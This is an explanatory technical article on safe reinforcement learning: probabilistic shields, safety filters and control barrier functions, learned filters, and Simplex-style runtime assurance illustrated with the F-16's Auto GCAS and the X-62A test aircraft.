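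The shield enforces the limit through a budget. This builds on a method from *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which required the probabilities to be known. The policy starts with a budget equal to the permitted total risk. With each action, it assigns a budget to every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, must not exceed the current budget, and no state may get less than the lowest risk achievable from it.

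In the two-room example, the policy starts with a budget of 0.5. Before the coin toss, it could assign 1 to the first room and 0 to the second, which averages 0.5 and lets it be reckless only in the first room. It could also do the reverse. The shield can therefore allow both acceptable policies without allowing the third. This is compatible with the impossibility proof of Heck and colleagues, because their shields receive only the history and the proposed action, whereas here the policy must also commit in advance to how it will divide the risk.

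Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested this on video streaming, a grid with bombs and a version of Pacman, using 10 to 20,000 samples of each action in each state. With small or moderate numbers of samples, shields that used simple estimates often broke the safety limit, though their policies earned high rewards. The robust shields met the limit in every test where the software could build one. With too few samples of the slippery Pacman game, the intervals were too wide for any shield to guarantee the required safety. More data narrowed the intervals and raised the rewards. Each evaluation used only 15 episodes, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the test results.

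In these experiments, the data came from software that sampled every action in every state of a simulator, including the dangerous ones. If the simulator differs from the real system, the shield's model will be wrong even if its intervals are narrow.

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, collect the data during training instead. Their method must be given the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. It counts how often each outcome occurs as the agent acts and recomputes the shield every 1,000 episodes. At first the shield rates nearly every action as too risky, whether the action is dangerous or the agent has hardly tried it. If the shield blocked both kinds, the agent might never learn which actions are safe. The agent therefore ignores the shield on 5 percent of its steps and picks a random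 action. This helps it find better routes, but the shield then can't guarantee safety during training.

After training, shielded policies were often much safer than unshielded ones. In a simulation where an agent visits checkpoints near a gravity well, 99.2 percent of episodes were unsafe without a shield and about 4 percent with the adaptive shield. A shield given the true probabilities did about as well, at 4.5 percent. But the adaptive shield was much more restrictive, and its policy earned a reward of about 8, compared with 20 for the policy whose shield had the true probabilities. In an aircraft simulation, 8.3 percent of episodes were unsafe, although the shield's threshold was 5 percent. There the shield often found no action that met the threshold and allowed the least risky ones instead.

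The shield's look-ahead distance could matter even more. In one environment, the agent chose between two roads and then followed its choice for 100 steps. One road was safe, and the other offered a higher reward but could lead to an unsafe state. With shields that looked up to 75 steps ahead, the agent took the risky road and 40.1 percent of episodes were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With shields that looked 100 or more steps ahead, it took the safe road and no episodes were unsafe.

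Waga and colleagues' method requires even less prior knowledge. Their software learns a model entirely from the agent's experience and treats states as equivalent when they have led to similar results. The shield can therefore block an action that resembles an earlier mistake, even if the agent has never tried it in that state. It allows actions unlike anything in the data, because otherwise the agent couldn't learn. The shield significantly reduced the number of harmful events during training but could not rule them out, because it has no basis for blocking the first mistake of a new kind.

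Feng and colleagues' shield can learn without losing its safety guarantee because an expert supplies the form of the model and only some of its quantities are unknown. In one version of their train model, the actual acceleration is θ times the commanded acceleration plus a constant φ. The shield starts with cautious bounds on θ and φ and tightens them as noisy measurements arrive, using statistical rules that the expert has proved sound. Suppose full braking should slow the train at 1 m/s², but the initial bounds guarantee only 0.5 m/s². At 20 m/s, the shield must then reserve 400 m for stopping. If measurements show that the brakes provide at least 0.8 m/s², it can reduce this to 250 m. The proof assumes that θ and φ are constant, so if rain then makes the rails slippery, the train may need more than the reserved 250 m to stop.

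## Correcting continuous actions and learning behind the correction

The shield for the water tank had to check only two actions, opening and closing the valve. A robot's speed can take any value in a range, so software can't check every option in turn. Instead, a safety filter, a component that checks proposed actions and changes unsafe ones, has to calculate an acceptable speed. This correction also affects learning, because a policy trained behind a filter is never trained on the results of its unsafe proposals and so may never learn to stop making them.

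### Replacing, projecting and masking

Suppose a robot can move left or right at up to 3 m/s, and a nearby wall makes it unsafe to move right at more than 1 m/s. The policy proposes 2 m/s to the right. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways for a filter to handle this:

- Action replacement executes some other safe action, which need not resemble the proposal. It can be a random choice from the safe range or the output of a failsafe controller, such as standing still.
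- Action projection executes the safe action closest to the proposal, which here is 1 m/s to the right.
- Action masking restricts the policy's options in advance, like a preemptive shield. With continuous actions, software can rescale the policy's full range to fit inside the safe one.

To project an action p, software solves an optimisation problem at every step:

minimise ‖a − p‖² over all actions a that are safe in the current state

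Here ‖a − p‖² is the sum of the squared changes in each action dimension. If the safety limits are linear in a, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly.

Masking is harder with continuous actions. Krasowski and colleagues propose a version that requires the full range and the safe range to have the same centre. The robot's safe range runs from 3 m/s left to 1 m/s right, so software would have to shrink it to 1 m/s in either direction. A proposal of 2 m/s to the right then becomes 0.67 m/s, and a harmless 0.9 m/s becomes 0.3 m/s. The robot also can't move away from the wall faster than 1 m/s.

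All three methods can guarantee safety for any policy under the same conditions as a shield.

### A speed limit that shrinks near a wall

A control barrier function is a common way to define the safe actions for a projection. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. The filter permits only actions that satisfy

dh/dt + αh ≥ 0

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. So h may fall, but no faster than α times its current value.

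For a robot that can change its speed instantly, h can be the distance d to a wall. If the robot approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ αd. With α = 0.5 per second, the filter reduces a requested approach speed of 3 m/s to 2 m/s when the robot is 4 m from the wall, and to 0.5 m/s when it is 1 m away. The filter leaves any requested movement along the wall unchanged.

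The robot never reaches the wall, because its speed limit falls along with the distance. If it starts 4 m away and always moves at the limit, the distance after t seconds is 4 × e^(−0.5t) metres. That is 1.5 m after two seconds and about 3 cm after ten.

Real software updates the speed at intervals. If it updates every 0.1 seconds, the robot can cover at most 5 percent of the remaining distance before the next update. If it updated only every three seconds, a robot 4 m from the wall could travel 6 m at its permitted 2 m/s. The interval multiplied by α must therefore be less than 1.

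With this filter, no policy can make the robot hit the wall, as long as the distance measurement is right. If the sensor reads half a metre too high, the filter still permits 0.25 m/s when the robot touches the wall. Designers can subtract a safety margin from h to allow for such errors. But finding a suitable h can be difficult, and Krasowski and colleagues note that it is especially difficult when obstacles move.

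### When braking is limited

The limit of 0.5 × d also works only if the robot can brake fast enough to obey it. At 4 m from the wall, the filter permits 2 m/s, and the robot must then brake at 1 m/s² to stay within the limit. If its brakes provide only 0.4 m/s², it needs v²/(2 × 0.4) = 5 m to stop, so it hits the wall at about 0.9 m/s even at full braking.

A filter for this robot has to account for speed as well as distance. One safe rule is to keep the stopping distance within the available distance, as in the earlier train example. With braking of 0.4 m/s² and 4 m available, the speed limit is √(2 × 0.4 × 4), or about 1.8 m/s.

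Another approach applies the barrier condition twice. It defines a second quantity, ψ = dh/dt + α₁h, and requires dψ/dt + α₂ψ ≥ 0. This turns the limit on speed into a limit on acceleration. For the robot, with both constants at 0.5, the acceleration toward the wall must not exceed 0.25d − v. At 4 m and 2 m/s, the limit is −1 m/s², which requires the robot to brake harder than it can.

Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) note in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* that such states can occur when a policy sets acceleration. Their filter then violates the condition as little as possible, so the software still gets an answer, but safety is not guaranteed.

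Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tested a barrier that ignores the limit on acceleration. In their simulation, an object on a line had to stay within 1 unit of the centre, could accelerate at no more than 1 unit per second squared, and earned more reward outside the safe zone. They trained policies behind a barrier that limited only the object's speed. With α = 0.5, the object stayed in the safe zone in 99.95 percent of the runs where that was possible, although the policies earned less than the best safe controller. With α = 3, it left the safe zone in every run. That barrier allows a speed of 3 at the centre, from which the object needs 4.5 units to stop.

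### A correction learned from data

Barrier functions usually require a model of how the system moves. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, developed a safety layer for systems such as data-centre cooling, where engineers may have records of past operation but no exact model. A small neural network learns how strongly each part of an action affects a safety measurement, such as a temperature. The predicted next value is

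next c = c + g₁a₁ + g₂a₂ + …

where c is the current value, a₁ and a₂ are parts of the action, and the network calculates g₁ and g₂ from the current state. Because the prediction is linear in the action, the nearest safe action has a simple formula. If the limit is C, the layer computes

λ = max(0, (predicted next c − C) / (g₁² + g₂² + …))

and subtracts λ × g₁ from a₁, λ × g₂ from a₂, and so on.

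Suppose a room is at 22 °C and must not exceed 24 °C. Over the next step, one heater can warm it by 2 °C at full power and another by 1 °C. If the policy requests full power from both, the predicted temperature is 25 °C, one degree too high. Then λ = 1/(2² + 1²) = 0.2, so the layer reduces the stronger heater to 0.6 of full power and the weaker one to 0.8. The new predicted temperature is 22 + 1.2 + 0.8 = 24 °C.

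The formula assumes that at most one limit requires a correction at a time. Near a corner, steering away from one wall could send a robot into another, though Dalal and colleagues found that corners caused no problems in their tests. The formula also doesn't account for what the equipment can do. If the room were already at 26 °C, the formula would give a negative value for heater power.

The researchers tested the layer in four simulated tasks, two with a ball and two with a spaceship. The network trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. To allow for momentum, the layer started correcting before the object reached the boundary. No violations occurred in any of the ten training runs per task, even while the policies were still untrained. When they instead penalised policies for approaching the boundary, many episodes ended in violations at every setting they tried. In the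 spaceship tasks, only the policies with the safety layer learned to reach the target.

These results cover many different policies, because each policy kept changing as it learned. But they don't prove the layer would work for every policy, since the network's predictions could be wrong in states that the random actions never reached. Dalal and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out data was a poor guide to safety. When they repeated one random action throughout each training episode, predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well.

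### Comparing the three methods

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. They used five learning algorithms and trained each configuration ten times. Policies with a filter never violated the safety limits, while policies without one still did so after their performance had levelled off.

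On the quadrotor task, replacing unsafe actions with random safe ones earned the highest average reward, and the filter intervened less often than with projection. One reason may be that projection moves an unsafe action only to the edge of the safe range. This often leaves fewer safe options at the next step, so several unsafe proposals in a row can leave the policy with very little choice. Projection also ran into small numerical errors that prevented the software from finding a solution. Masking worked well for the pendulum but gave mixed results for the quadrotor.

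Subtracting a fixed penalty from the reward at each intervention improved both replacement and projection. Filtered policies with this penalty earned more on average than unfiltered ones and triggered the filter less often.

The advantage of random replacement may not hold for other tasks. A balancing policy gets the most reward by staying near the middle of the safe region, so a random safe action often does little harm. When the best route passes close to an obstacle, the nearest safe action may be much better than a random one. Krasowski and colleagues recommend projection mainly to engineers who already have a suitable barrier function or predictive model.

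### Many proposals, one executed action

When the robot is 4 m from the wall, the filter reduces proposed speeds of 2.5, 3 and 10 m/s to 2 m/s, so the robot moves identically and earns the same reward for all three. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues call this action aliasing in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) and show how it can stop a policy from improving.

Many learning algorithms train a second network, the critic, to predict the future reward of each action. They then adjust the policy in whichever direction raises the prediction. Suppose the best speed at 4 m is 1.5 m/s, because the robot has to turn soon. A policy that proposes 1.8 m/s can learn to slow down, because slightly lower speeds bring more reward. If the policy proposes 3 m/s, the robot moves at 2 m/s, as it would if the policy proposed 2.9 or 3.1. All three proposals bring the same reward, so with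 an accurate critic the policy keeps proposing 3 m/s.

With several action dimensions, the policy can still learn to move along the safety limit but gets no signal to move back across it. Markgraf and colleagues illustrate this with one state of the quadrotor task. Without a filter, the policy reached the best action, which was safe, after 50 updates. With a filter, the policy's proposals never became safe, and the corrected action was worse than the best one.

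The learning algorithm can instead treat the correction as part of the policy. The critic then evaluates only executed actions, but the policy still gets no signal, because changing the proposal from 3 to 2.9 m/s doesn't change the executed speed. Markgraf and colleagues compared this approach with treating the filter as part of the environment, using an algorithm that always proposes the same action in a given state. The environment approach often worked better, especially on the more complex tasks, while some runs of the other approach never learned the task. The critic's errors can give the policy a nonzero gradient in the environment approach, whereas a small change in an unsafe proposal has exactly zero effect in the direction of the correction when the correction is part of the policy.

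Filters that switch to a fixed fallback have the same problem in a stronger form. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out that the executed action then doesn't depend on the policy at all. It proposes a gradual transition instead, in which the policy acts more cautiously and explores less as the safety margin shrinks.

The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, such as the squared difference between the proposed and executed speeds. Proposals of 2.5, 3 and 10 m/s would receive penalties of 0.25, 1 and 64, so the policy learns to move toward the limit. Once its proposals are safe, it can learn that 1.5 m/s is better than 2.

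Penalties don't always help. With an algorithm that samples actions from a learned distribution, penalties clearly improved results for the pendulum and the quadrotor, and slightly for a building's energy system. They made results slightly worse in a navigation task where the best path ran close to obstacles. Markgraf and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of balancing performance against safety when the two conflict.

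### Policies that depend on the filter

A policy that keeps proposing 3 m/s does no damage while the filter works, but it may crash if the filter fails or someone removes it. Gadipudi and colleagues measured this with simulated robots that had to reach their goals without hitting obstacles or one another. When the filter was removed, policies that a standard algorithm had trained behind it collided in 98 percent of episodes. The filter had hidden the consequences of unsafe actions during training. It had also kept the robots out of near-collisions, so the policies had little experience escaping them.

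Removing the filter can still be worthwhile. A central filter needs the position and proposed action of every robot. With 20 robots, it took 16.9 milliseconds per step, a third of the available time, while a policy that ran separately on each robot took 0.6 milliseconds.

Gadipudi and colleagues therefore trained policies to avoid collisions without a filter's help. Their algorithm learns only from the actions that the robots actually executed, so it never attributes the result of a corrected action to the unsafe action that the policy proposed. It also generates artificial near-collisions, uses the filter to compute a safe action for each, and trains the policy to imitate those actions. When policies received only what the robots sensed of their surroundings, there were no collisions in 1,800 test episodes without a filter. With an earlier method that adds barrier-based rewards, robots collided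 in up to 44 percent of episodes under the same conditions. The new method was less reliable when policies received information about the whole scene, and robots collided in up to 8.3 percent of episodes.

They also prove that small mistakes have a limited effect. If a robot sets its speed directly and never exceeds the barrier's limit by more than e, then h never falls below −e/α. With α = 0.5 per second and an excess of at most 0.1 m/s, the robot can go at most 0.2 m past the edge of its safety margin, however long it runs. A margin of more than 0.2 m would prevent a collision.

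This result holds only if the policy's errors stay small in every state it reaches, which has to be verified for each trained policy. A working filter doesn't require this evidence. Training a policy to imitate the filter is therefore more useful as protection in case the filter fails than as a reason to remove the filter.

### When filtering costs nothing

A filter doesn't have to reduce performance, although action aliasing might suggest that it does. In *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, the best policy behind a filter earns as much reward as the best policy that is safe on its own.

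A perfect filter leaves safe actions unchanged, so the best safe policy earns the same reward with the filter as without it. The filter also makes every other policy act safely, so none of them can earn more than the best safe policy. The highest reward achievable by acting safely is therefore the same with or without the filter.

The proof depends on several conditions:

- The filter is perfect. It blocks every action that could make a later failure unavoidable, and it never changes any other action.
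- Every training episode starts in a state from which the system can stay safe.
- The environment, the rewards and the filter don't change over time, and the rewards have a finite limit.
- The same filter is active after training.

Even then, the result shows only that the filter doesn't exclude the best behaviour. A particular algorithm may not find it, and the filter can make it harder to find, so the result is consistent with action aliasing. Markgraf and colleagues prove a similar equality between the best achievable results of their two approaches, yet some of their training runs got stuck.

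The proof also allows a policy to depend on the filter. If 2 m/s is the best safe speed, a policy that proposes 10 m/s is just as good behind the filter as one that proposes 2, so the same filter has to stay in place after training. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), which applies safety filters to a two-player robot game, also says it is critical to use the same filter in training and deployment. In that game, the policy learns tactics that avoid unnecessary interventions.

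Oh and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated car in two tasks, driving to a goal and circling quickly inside a walled area. One filter, which simulated each proposed action followed by an attempt to stop safely, prevented every violation during training. Another, which relied on a neural network's estimate of whether the situation was safe, allowed some violations, but fewer than either of two standard algorithms without a filter. With either filter, the policies eventually earned at least as much reward as the unfiltered ones.

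### Filters that are themselves learned

For a robot with dozens of joints, engineers may not be able to calculate a perfect filter, so several projects in 2026 trained neural networks to approximate one. FAITH, a filter developed by Zhang and colleagues, uses a critic that estimates the worst future violation after each action, assuming the robot then acts as safely as possible. A second network changes the proposed action as little as it can while keeping the estimate within the safety limit. The task policy trains with this filter in place and earns reward only for the task.

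FAITH was tested on a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints that had to keep its whole body out of a protected area, such as the space around a person. The robot walked in both tasks, and in one it was also pushed at the start. The comparison was an ordinary policy with an added barrier that limits only walking speed. Each result comes from 4,096 runs.

| Controller | Walking: safe runs | Walking: reward | Pushed: safe runs | Pushed: reward |
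|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80.37% | 2,428 | 21.53% | 123 |
| Speed barrier, α = 0 | 99.95% | 2,094 | 84.52% | 116 |
| Speed barrier, α = 1 | 99.71% | 2,362 | 78.56% | 117 |
| FAITH | 99.95% | 2,365 | 85.45% | 80 |

FAITH kept 97 percent of the unfiltered reward in the walking task, but its advantage over the simple barrier was small. With α = 1, the barrier earned almost the same reward and had about 12 unsafe runs, compared with 2 for FAITH. The policy used with the barrier had also not trained with it, which may have put the barrier at a disadvantage.

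After a hard push, the robot may have no safe action left, in which case a projection has no solution. FAITH then moves toward the action with the lowest predicted harm. In some runs, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the protected area, which explains the lower reward in the pushed task.

Zhang and colleagues state that the optimality proof doesn't guarantee anything about the controller they deployed, because its filter is only an approximation. The filter also depends on how they trained it. In the task with an object on a line, reducing the weight on safety to a quarter of its value made almost every run unsafe. In a simulated driving task, policies trained without accounting for the filter's corrections earned less than half as much reward as policies that accounted for them.

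A learned filter can also be too strict, in which case it fails the other half of the definition of a perfect filter. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this effect. When the researchers removed a training term that discouraged large corrections, the filter still worked but the policy performed worse.

Some learned filters have partial guarantees. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the filter in the form of a quadratic program so that it can be checked mathematically after training, but the check doesn't yet cover uncertainty about the system. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues, 2026) uses data to estimate a set of states in which a system can stay for a fixed number of steps with a chosen probability. The risk accumulates over longer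 runs, as it does with a per-action shield. The estimate is also correct only with a stated confidence, and the guarantee doesn't automatically hold when the filter keeps updating itself from the same data.

*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) found that recognising danger is easier than choosing a safe action. The experiments used models that control simulated robot arms from camera images and written instructions. A filter simulated the model's proposed movement and checked for safety violations, such as pushing an unrelated object more than 5 mm. If it found any, it simulated 15 alternatives from the same model and chose the one with the fewest. With an exact copy of the simulator, the filter raised the share of safe episodes on one benchmark from 70.5 to 94 percent, while task success fell from 88 to 83 percent.

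Learned predictors could not replace the simulator. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, five networks scored between 0.78 and 0.86 at detecting dangerous decisions. A sixth network that received no information about the proposed movement also scored 0.86. When the five ranked safe and unsafe movements in the same situation, they scored only about 0.55. They had mostly learned which situations were dangerous, perhaps because fewer than 4 percent of the decisions in their training data offered both safe and unsafe options.

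On another benchmark, a median error of about 3 mm in the measured positions of objects removed 70 percent of the safety gain from the exact simulator. The simulation was also too slow for real use. It took 5 to 8 seconds on average when the first proposal was unsafe, but the robot needed a new decision every quarter of a second.

In more than 40 percent of the decisions where the first proposal was unsafe, none of 64 proposals from the model was safe. The filter could therefore also use two fixed movements, lifting the arm straight up or lifting it away from the nearest object. In a separate test with one of the models, Bolla had the filter try only these two movements whenever the first proposal was unsafe. The share of safe episodes was within 0.8 percentage points of the full filter's on one benchmark and within 3.5 points on the other.

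## Handing control to a simple backup

In Bolla's experiments, a robot with two fixed arm movements to fall back on was almost as safe as one with a filter that searched for the best alternative. The Simplex architecture also relies on simple fallback behaviour. A capable but unverified controller, such as a learned policy, runs the system as long as a simple, trusted backup could still keep it safe. The backup takes over just before that stops being true. The fixed logic decides only which controller acts.

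### A fast sorter and a slow one

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, presented the general principle in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). Engineers could already use the architecture to upgrade control software without stopping the machine it ran. *The Simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades* (Seto, Krogh and colleagues, 1998) applied it to a standard process in semiconductor manufacturing.

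*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the principle with two sorting programs, a fast one that is too complex to verify and a slow one that has been proven correct. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, change or delete any. The component then checks in a single pass that the list is in order. If the check fails or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list, so the result is correct whatever the fast program does.

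A badly sorted list only wastes time, but a physical system such as a car can't undo a movement it has already made. There may also be no way to tell whether a steering or braking command is correct. Simplex therefore checks only whether the backup could still keep the system safe after the command. If it could, Simplex allows the command, even if it is a poor one.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for more than 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions in which the secondary controller can stabilise it.

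### Deriving the switching rule

A car that is two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't crashed yet, but nothing can prevent the crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to distinguish states that are acceptable now from states that can stay acceptable. A state is recoverable if the backup, starting from that state, avoids the harm forever. The switching rule has to hand control to the backup while the state is still recoverable.

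Suppose a learned policy drives a car at 20 m/s toward a stationary obstacle, and the backup brakes at 5 m/s². The car needs v²/(2b) = 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 m to stop, so it is in a recoverable state if the obstacle is at least 40 m away. If the software checks the distance every half-second, the car can travel another 10 m before the next check, so the backup must take over at any check where less than 50 m remains.

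This assumes that the policy holds the car's speed constant between checks. If the policy could accelerate at 3 m/s², the car would travel 10.4 m in the half-second and reach 21.5 m/s. It would then need 46.2 m to stop, so the limit would be about 57 m. The table shows how the limit depends on the backup and the checks, again for a car at 20 m/s.

| Backup and checks | Distance at which the backup must take over |
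|---|---|
| Brakes at 5 m/s², continuous checks | 40 m |
| Brakes at 5 m/s², checks every half-second | 50 m |
| The same, but the policy can accelerate at 3 m/s² | 57 m |
| Brakes at 8 m/s², checks every half-second | 35 m |
| Brakes at 2.5 m/s² on a wet road, checks every half-second | 90 m |
| A person who takes 2 seconds to start braking at 5 m/s², checks every half-second | 90 m |

A better backup lets the policy keep control for longer. With stronger brakes, the policy can keep control until 35 m, but if the backup is a person with slow reactions, the policy has to give up control at 90 m.

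The 57 m limit allows for the worst thing the policy could do before the next check. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common technique of shrinking the recoverable region by the furthest the state could move in one time step. Hobbs and colleagues describe a less restrictive rule that predicts the result of the command the policy proposes. If the policy proposes holding 20 m/s at 52 m, the car would end up 42 m from the obstacle and need 40 m to stop, so the rule allows the command. If the policy proposes accelerating, the car would have 41.6 m left but need 46.2 m, so the backup brakes instead.

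The safety proof works like the one for a shield, with recoverable states in place of the winning region. If the car starts in a recoverable state, it never hits the obstacle, whichever policy is driving. But a bad policy can keep speeding toward obstacles until the backup brakes hard, and the car may then be hit from behind, so the split fails the any-policy test for rear-end collisions.

### Checking recoverability while the system runs

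The rule needs more assumptions in traffic. Suppose a car runs a learned policy alongside a rule-based backup and follows another car that is moving at 15 m/s. The following car can brake at 5 m/s² and needs 50 m to stop. If the car in front can also brake at 5 m/s², it needs 22.5 m to stop, so a gap of 27.5 m is enough. If it can brake at 8 m/s², it stops in 14 m and the gap must be about 36 m. A rule that underestimates how hard other cars can brake would leave the policy in control for too long.

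For complicated systems, engineers may be able to compute only a small part of the recoverable states in advance. The software can instead simulate the backup during operation. It predicts the state after the policy's command, simulates the backup from there, and accepts the command only if the simulated path stays safe and ends in a state where the system can safely remain. That state could be a standstill at the roadside for a car, or circling at a safe height for an aeroplane. Hobbs and colleagues note that longer simulations may be less accurate, so it helps to have a large safe region to aim for.

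Designers can combine the two methods. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that check a precomputed region first and run a further analysis only when the next predicted state falls outside it. This avoids some unnecessary handovers to the backup.

Checking during operation can remove the need to trust the backup. *Safe CPS from Unsafe Controllers* (2021) drops the requirement that engineers verify the backup in advance. In designs of this kind, the backup only proposes plans, such as "drive on for half a second, then brake to a stop" for a car. Trusted software checks each plan and stores the latest one that passes. If the next plan is unsafe or arrives late, the car follows the rest of the stored plan. Engineers must still trust the checking software and its model of the car and the road.

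### Giving control back

Suppose the policy regains control as soon as the distance is sufficient again. The backup brakes when the car is 49 m from the obstacle and moving at 20 m/s. Half a second later, the car is moving at 17.5 m/s and is 39.6 m away, slightly more than the 39.4 m that the rule now requires. The policy gets control back, holds the car's speed for half a second and loses control again. Passengers feel hard braking, then none, then hard braking again within a second and a half.

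Rapid switching can also wear out equipment. One remedy is to use different thresholds for taking and returning control, like the thermostat that takes over at 25 °C and keeps control until the room is back at 23 °C. Another is to keep the backup in control for a minimum time, which *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) does to let the system stabilise before the capable controller returns. Some systems stay under the backup until a person resets them. A longer wait reduces performance but doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the backup can keep a recoverable system safe indefinitely.

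### Fighter aircraft

The F-16 fighter has a backup of this kind for its human pilot, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS). Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at 5 g, or five times the force of gravity. It compares this path with a digital terrain map and takes over when the path, with a safety margin, would touch the ground.

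Hobbs and colleagues report that a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then levelled the wings and pulled up, and the aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

On its *Auto GCAS* page, Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with 12 saves involving 13 pilots. According to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, flying an intact aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 percent of F-16 fatalities, and the system can prevent 98 percent of these. The saves are good evidence that the backup works in real emergencies, but the count leaves out false alarms and the crashes that the system failed to prevent.

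The system has been in use on the newer F-35 since 2019. The US Navy is about to start installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*. Israel will soon add it to its F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026).

Learned controllers have flown with a similar safeguard on the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses for testing. According to The Air Current, an aviation news outlet, the aircraft's "safety trips" monitor more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, chief test pilot at the Air Force's test pilot school, found this disconcerting because things still seem to be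 getting worse at first.

Engineers had proven the safety trips in the late 1990s and left them unchanged when they installed AI controllers in 2022. AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to other flight-critical software over 21 test flights. In mock dogfights, the X-62A came within about 2,000 feet of an F-16 with a human pilot. Gray said that no test flight carried more risk than normal F-16 flying. The flights illustrate how Simplex lets engineers replace the policy without verifying the safety logic again. But the safety pilots were part of the backup, so the flights don't show that the automatic part would be enough without them.

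In July 2026, tests were under way on other F-16s fitted with an autonomy kit. D'Urso (2026), in *DARPA and USAF Fly F-16 with VENOM Autonomy Modification*, describes these tests as "human-on-the-loop", meaning a person supervises and can intervene. Military Embedded Systems reports in *AI-controlled F-16 begins autonomous flight testing for DARPA* that an AI agent has already controlled one of these aircraft in flight.

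### Sensors that the monitor and the policy share

The switching rule relies on the measured state, which can be wrong. If the car's distance sensor reads 20 m too high, the rule hands over control at a reading of 50 m, when the obstacle is 30 m away. Even if the backup brakes at once, the car hits the obstacle at 10 m/s. A policy that uses the same sensor doesn't help, because it receives the same wrong distance.

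*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that duplicating a component gives little protection against faults that affect every copy, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces shared failures. A camera and a radar, for instance, are less likely to miss the same obstacle than two identical cameras. Separate instruments can still fail together. In December 2023, an F-16's navigation system and its backup both failed during a flight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *F-16 Navigation System Failure in Bad Weather Led to Crash off Korea* (2024). The pilot ejected safely, but the aircraft was lost.

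A system that detects a sensor fault still needs a rule for how to respond. Auto GCAS must not start a recovery if a system it depends on has failed, because with a wrong attitude reading it could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. The pilot then flies without its protection. Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, chose the opposite response for a laboratory's model cars, which had been colliding because of location errors from a vision system. Crenshaw's Simplex design made the vision system output a confidence level with its location estimates. Cars stopped if their location was too uncertain, which is reasonable for a model car but impossible for a fighter aircraft in flight.

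### When the backup can't cope

Stopping isn't always safe for a full-sized car either. A backup that stops in the fast lane of a motorway or on a railway crossing avoids one collision but makes another more likely. A better backup might drive to the hard shoulder, but it then needs to steer, change lanes and predict traffic, which makes it harder to verify. An aircraft can circle, but only until it runs low on fuel.

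Separate backups for separate harms can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace. If the software deals with the most urgent danger first, it may avoid the ground by leaving the permitted airspace. A combined system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more and takes longer to develop.

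The system may also be in a state the backup can't handle. Auto GCAS does not start a recovery if the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too high an angle of attack, or during aerial refuelling. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha point out in *RSimplex* that physical damage can change how a system behaves, so the original backup may no longer work. A car's backup may also fail in rain if the switching rule is still set for a dry road.

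The backup and the switching rule also have to keep running. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If the controller, the backup and the switching rule share an operating system, a system crash can stop all three. Sha suggests putting the trusted part on a separate programmable chip. The policy must also be unable to corrupt or delay the backup, or the switching rule won't hold for every policy.

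### False alarms and the off switch

Emergencies are rare, so even a fairly accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms. If a car faces an emergency once in 10,000 hours and its monitor raises a false alarm once in 100 hours, 100 of every 101 takeovers are unnecessary. Larger margins for sensor error make this worse, because the backup then takes over in more situations that the policy would have handled.

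During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The developers therefore ranked "do no harm" first among its requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. Hobbs and colleagues report that this order was critical to the system's acceptance.

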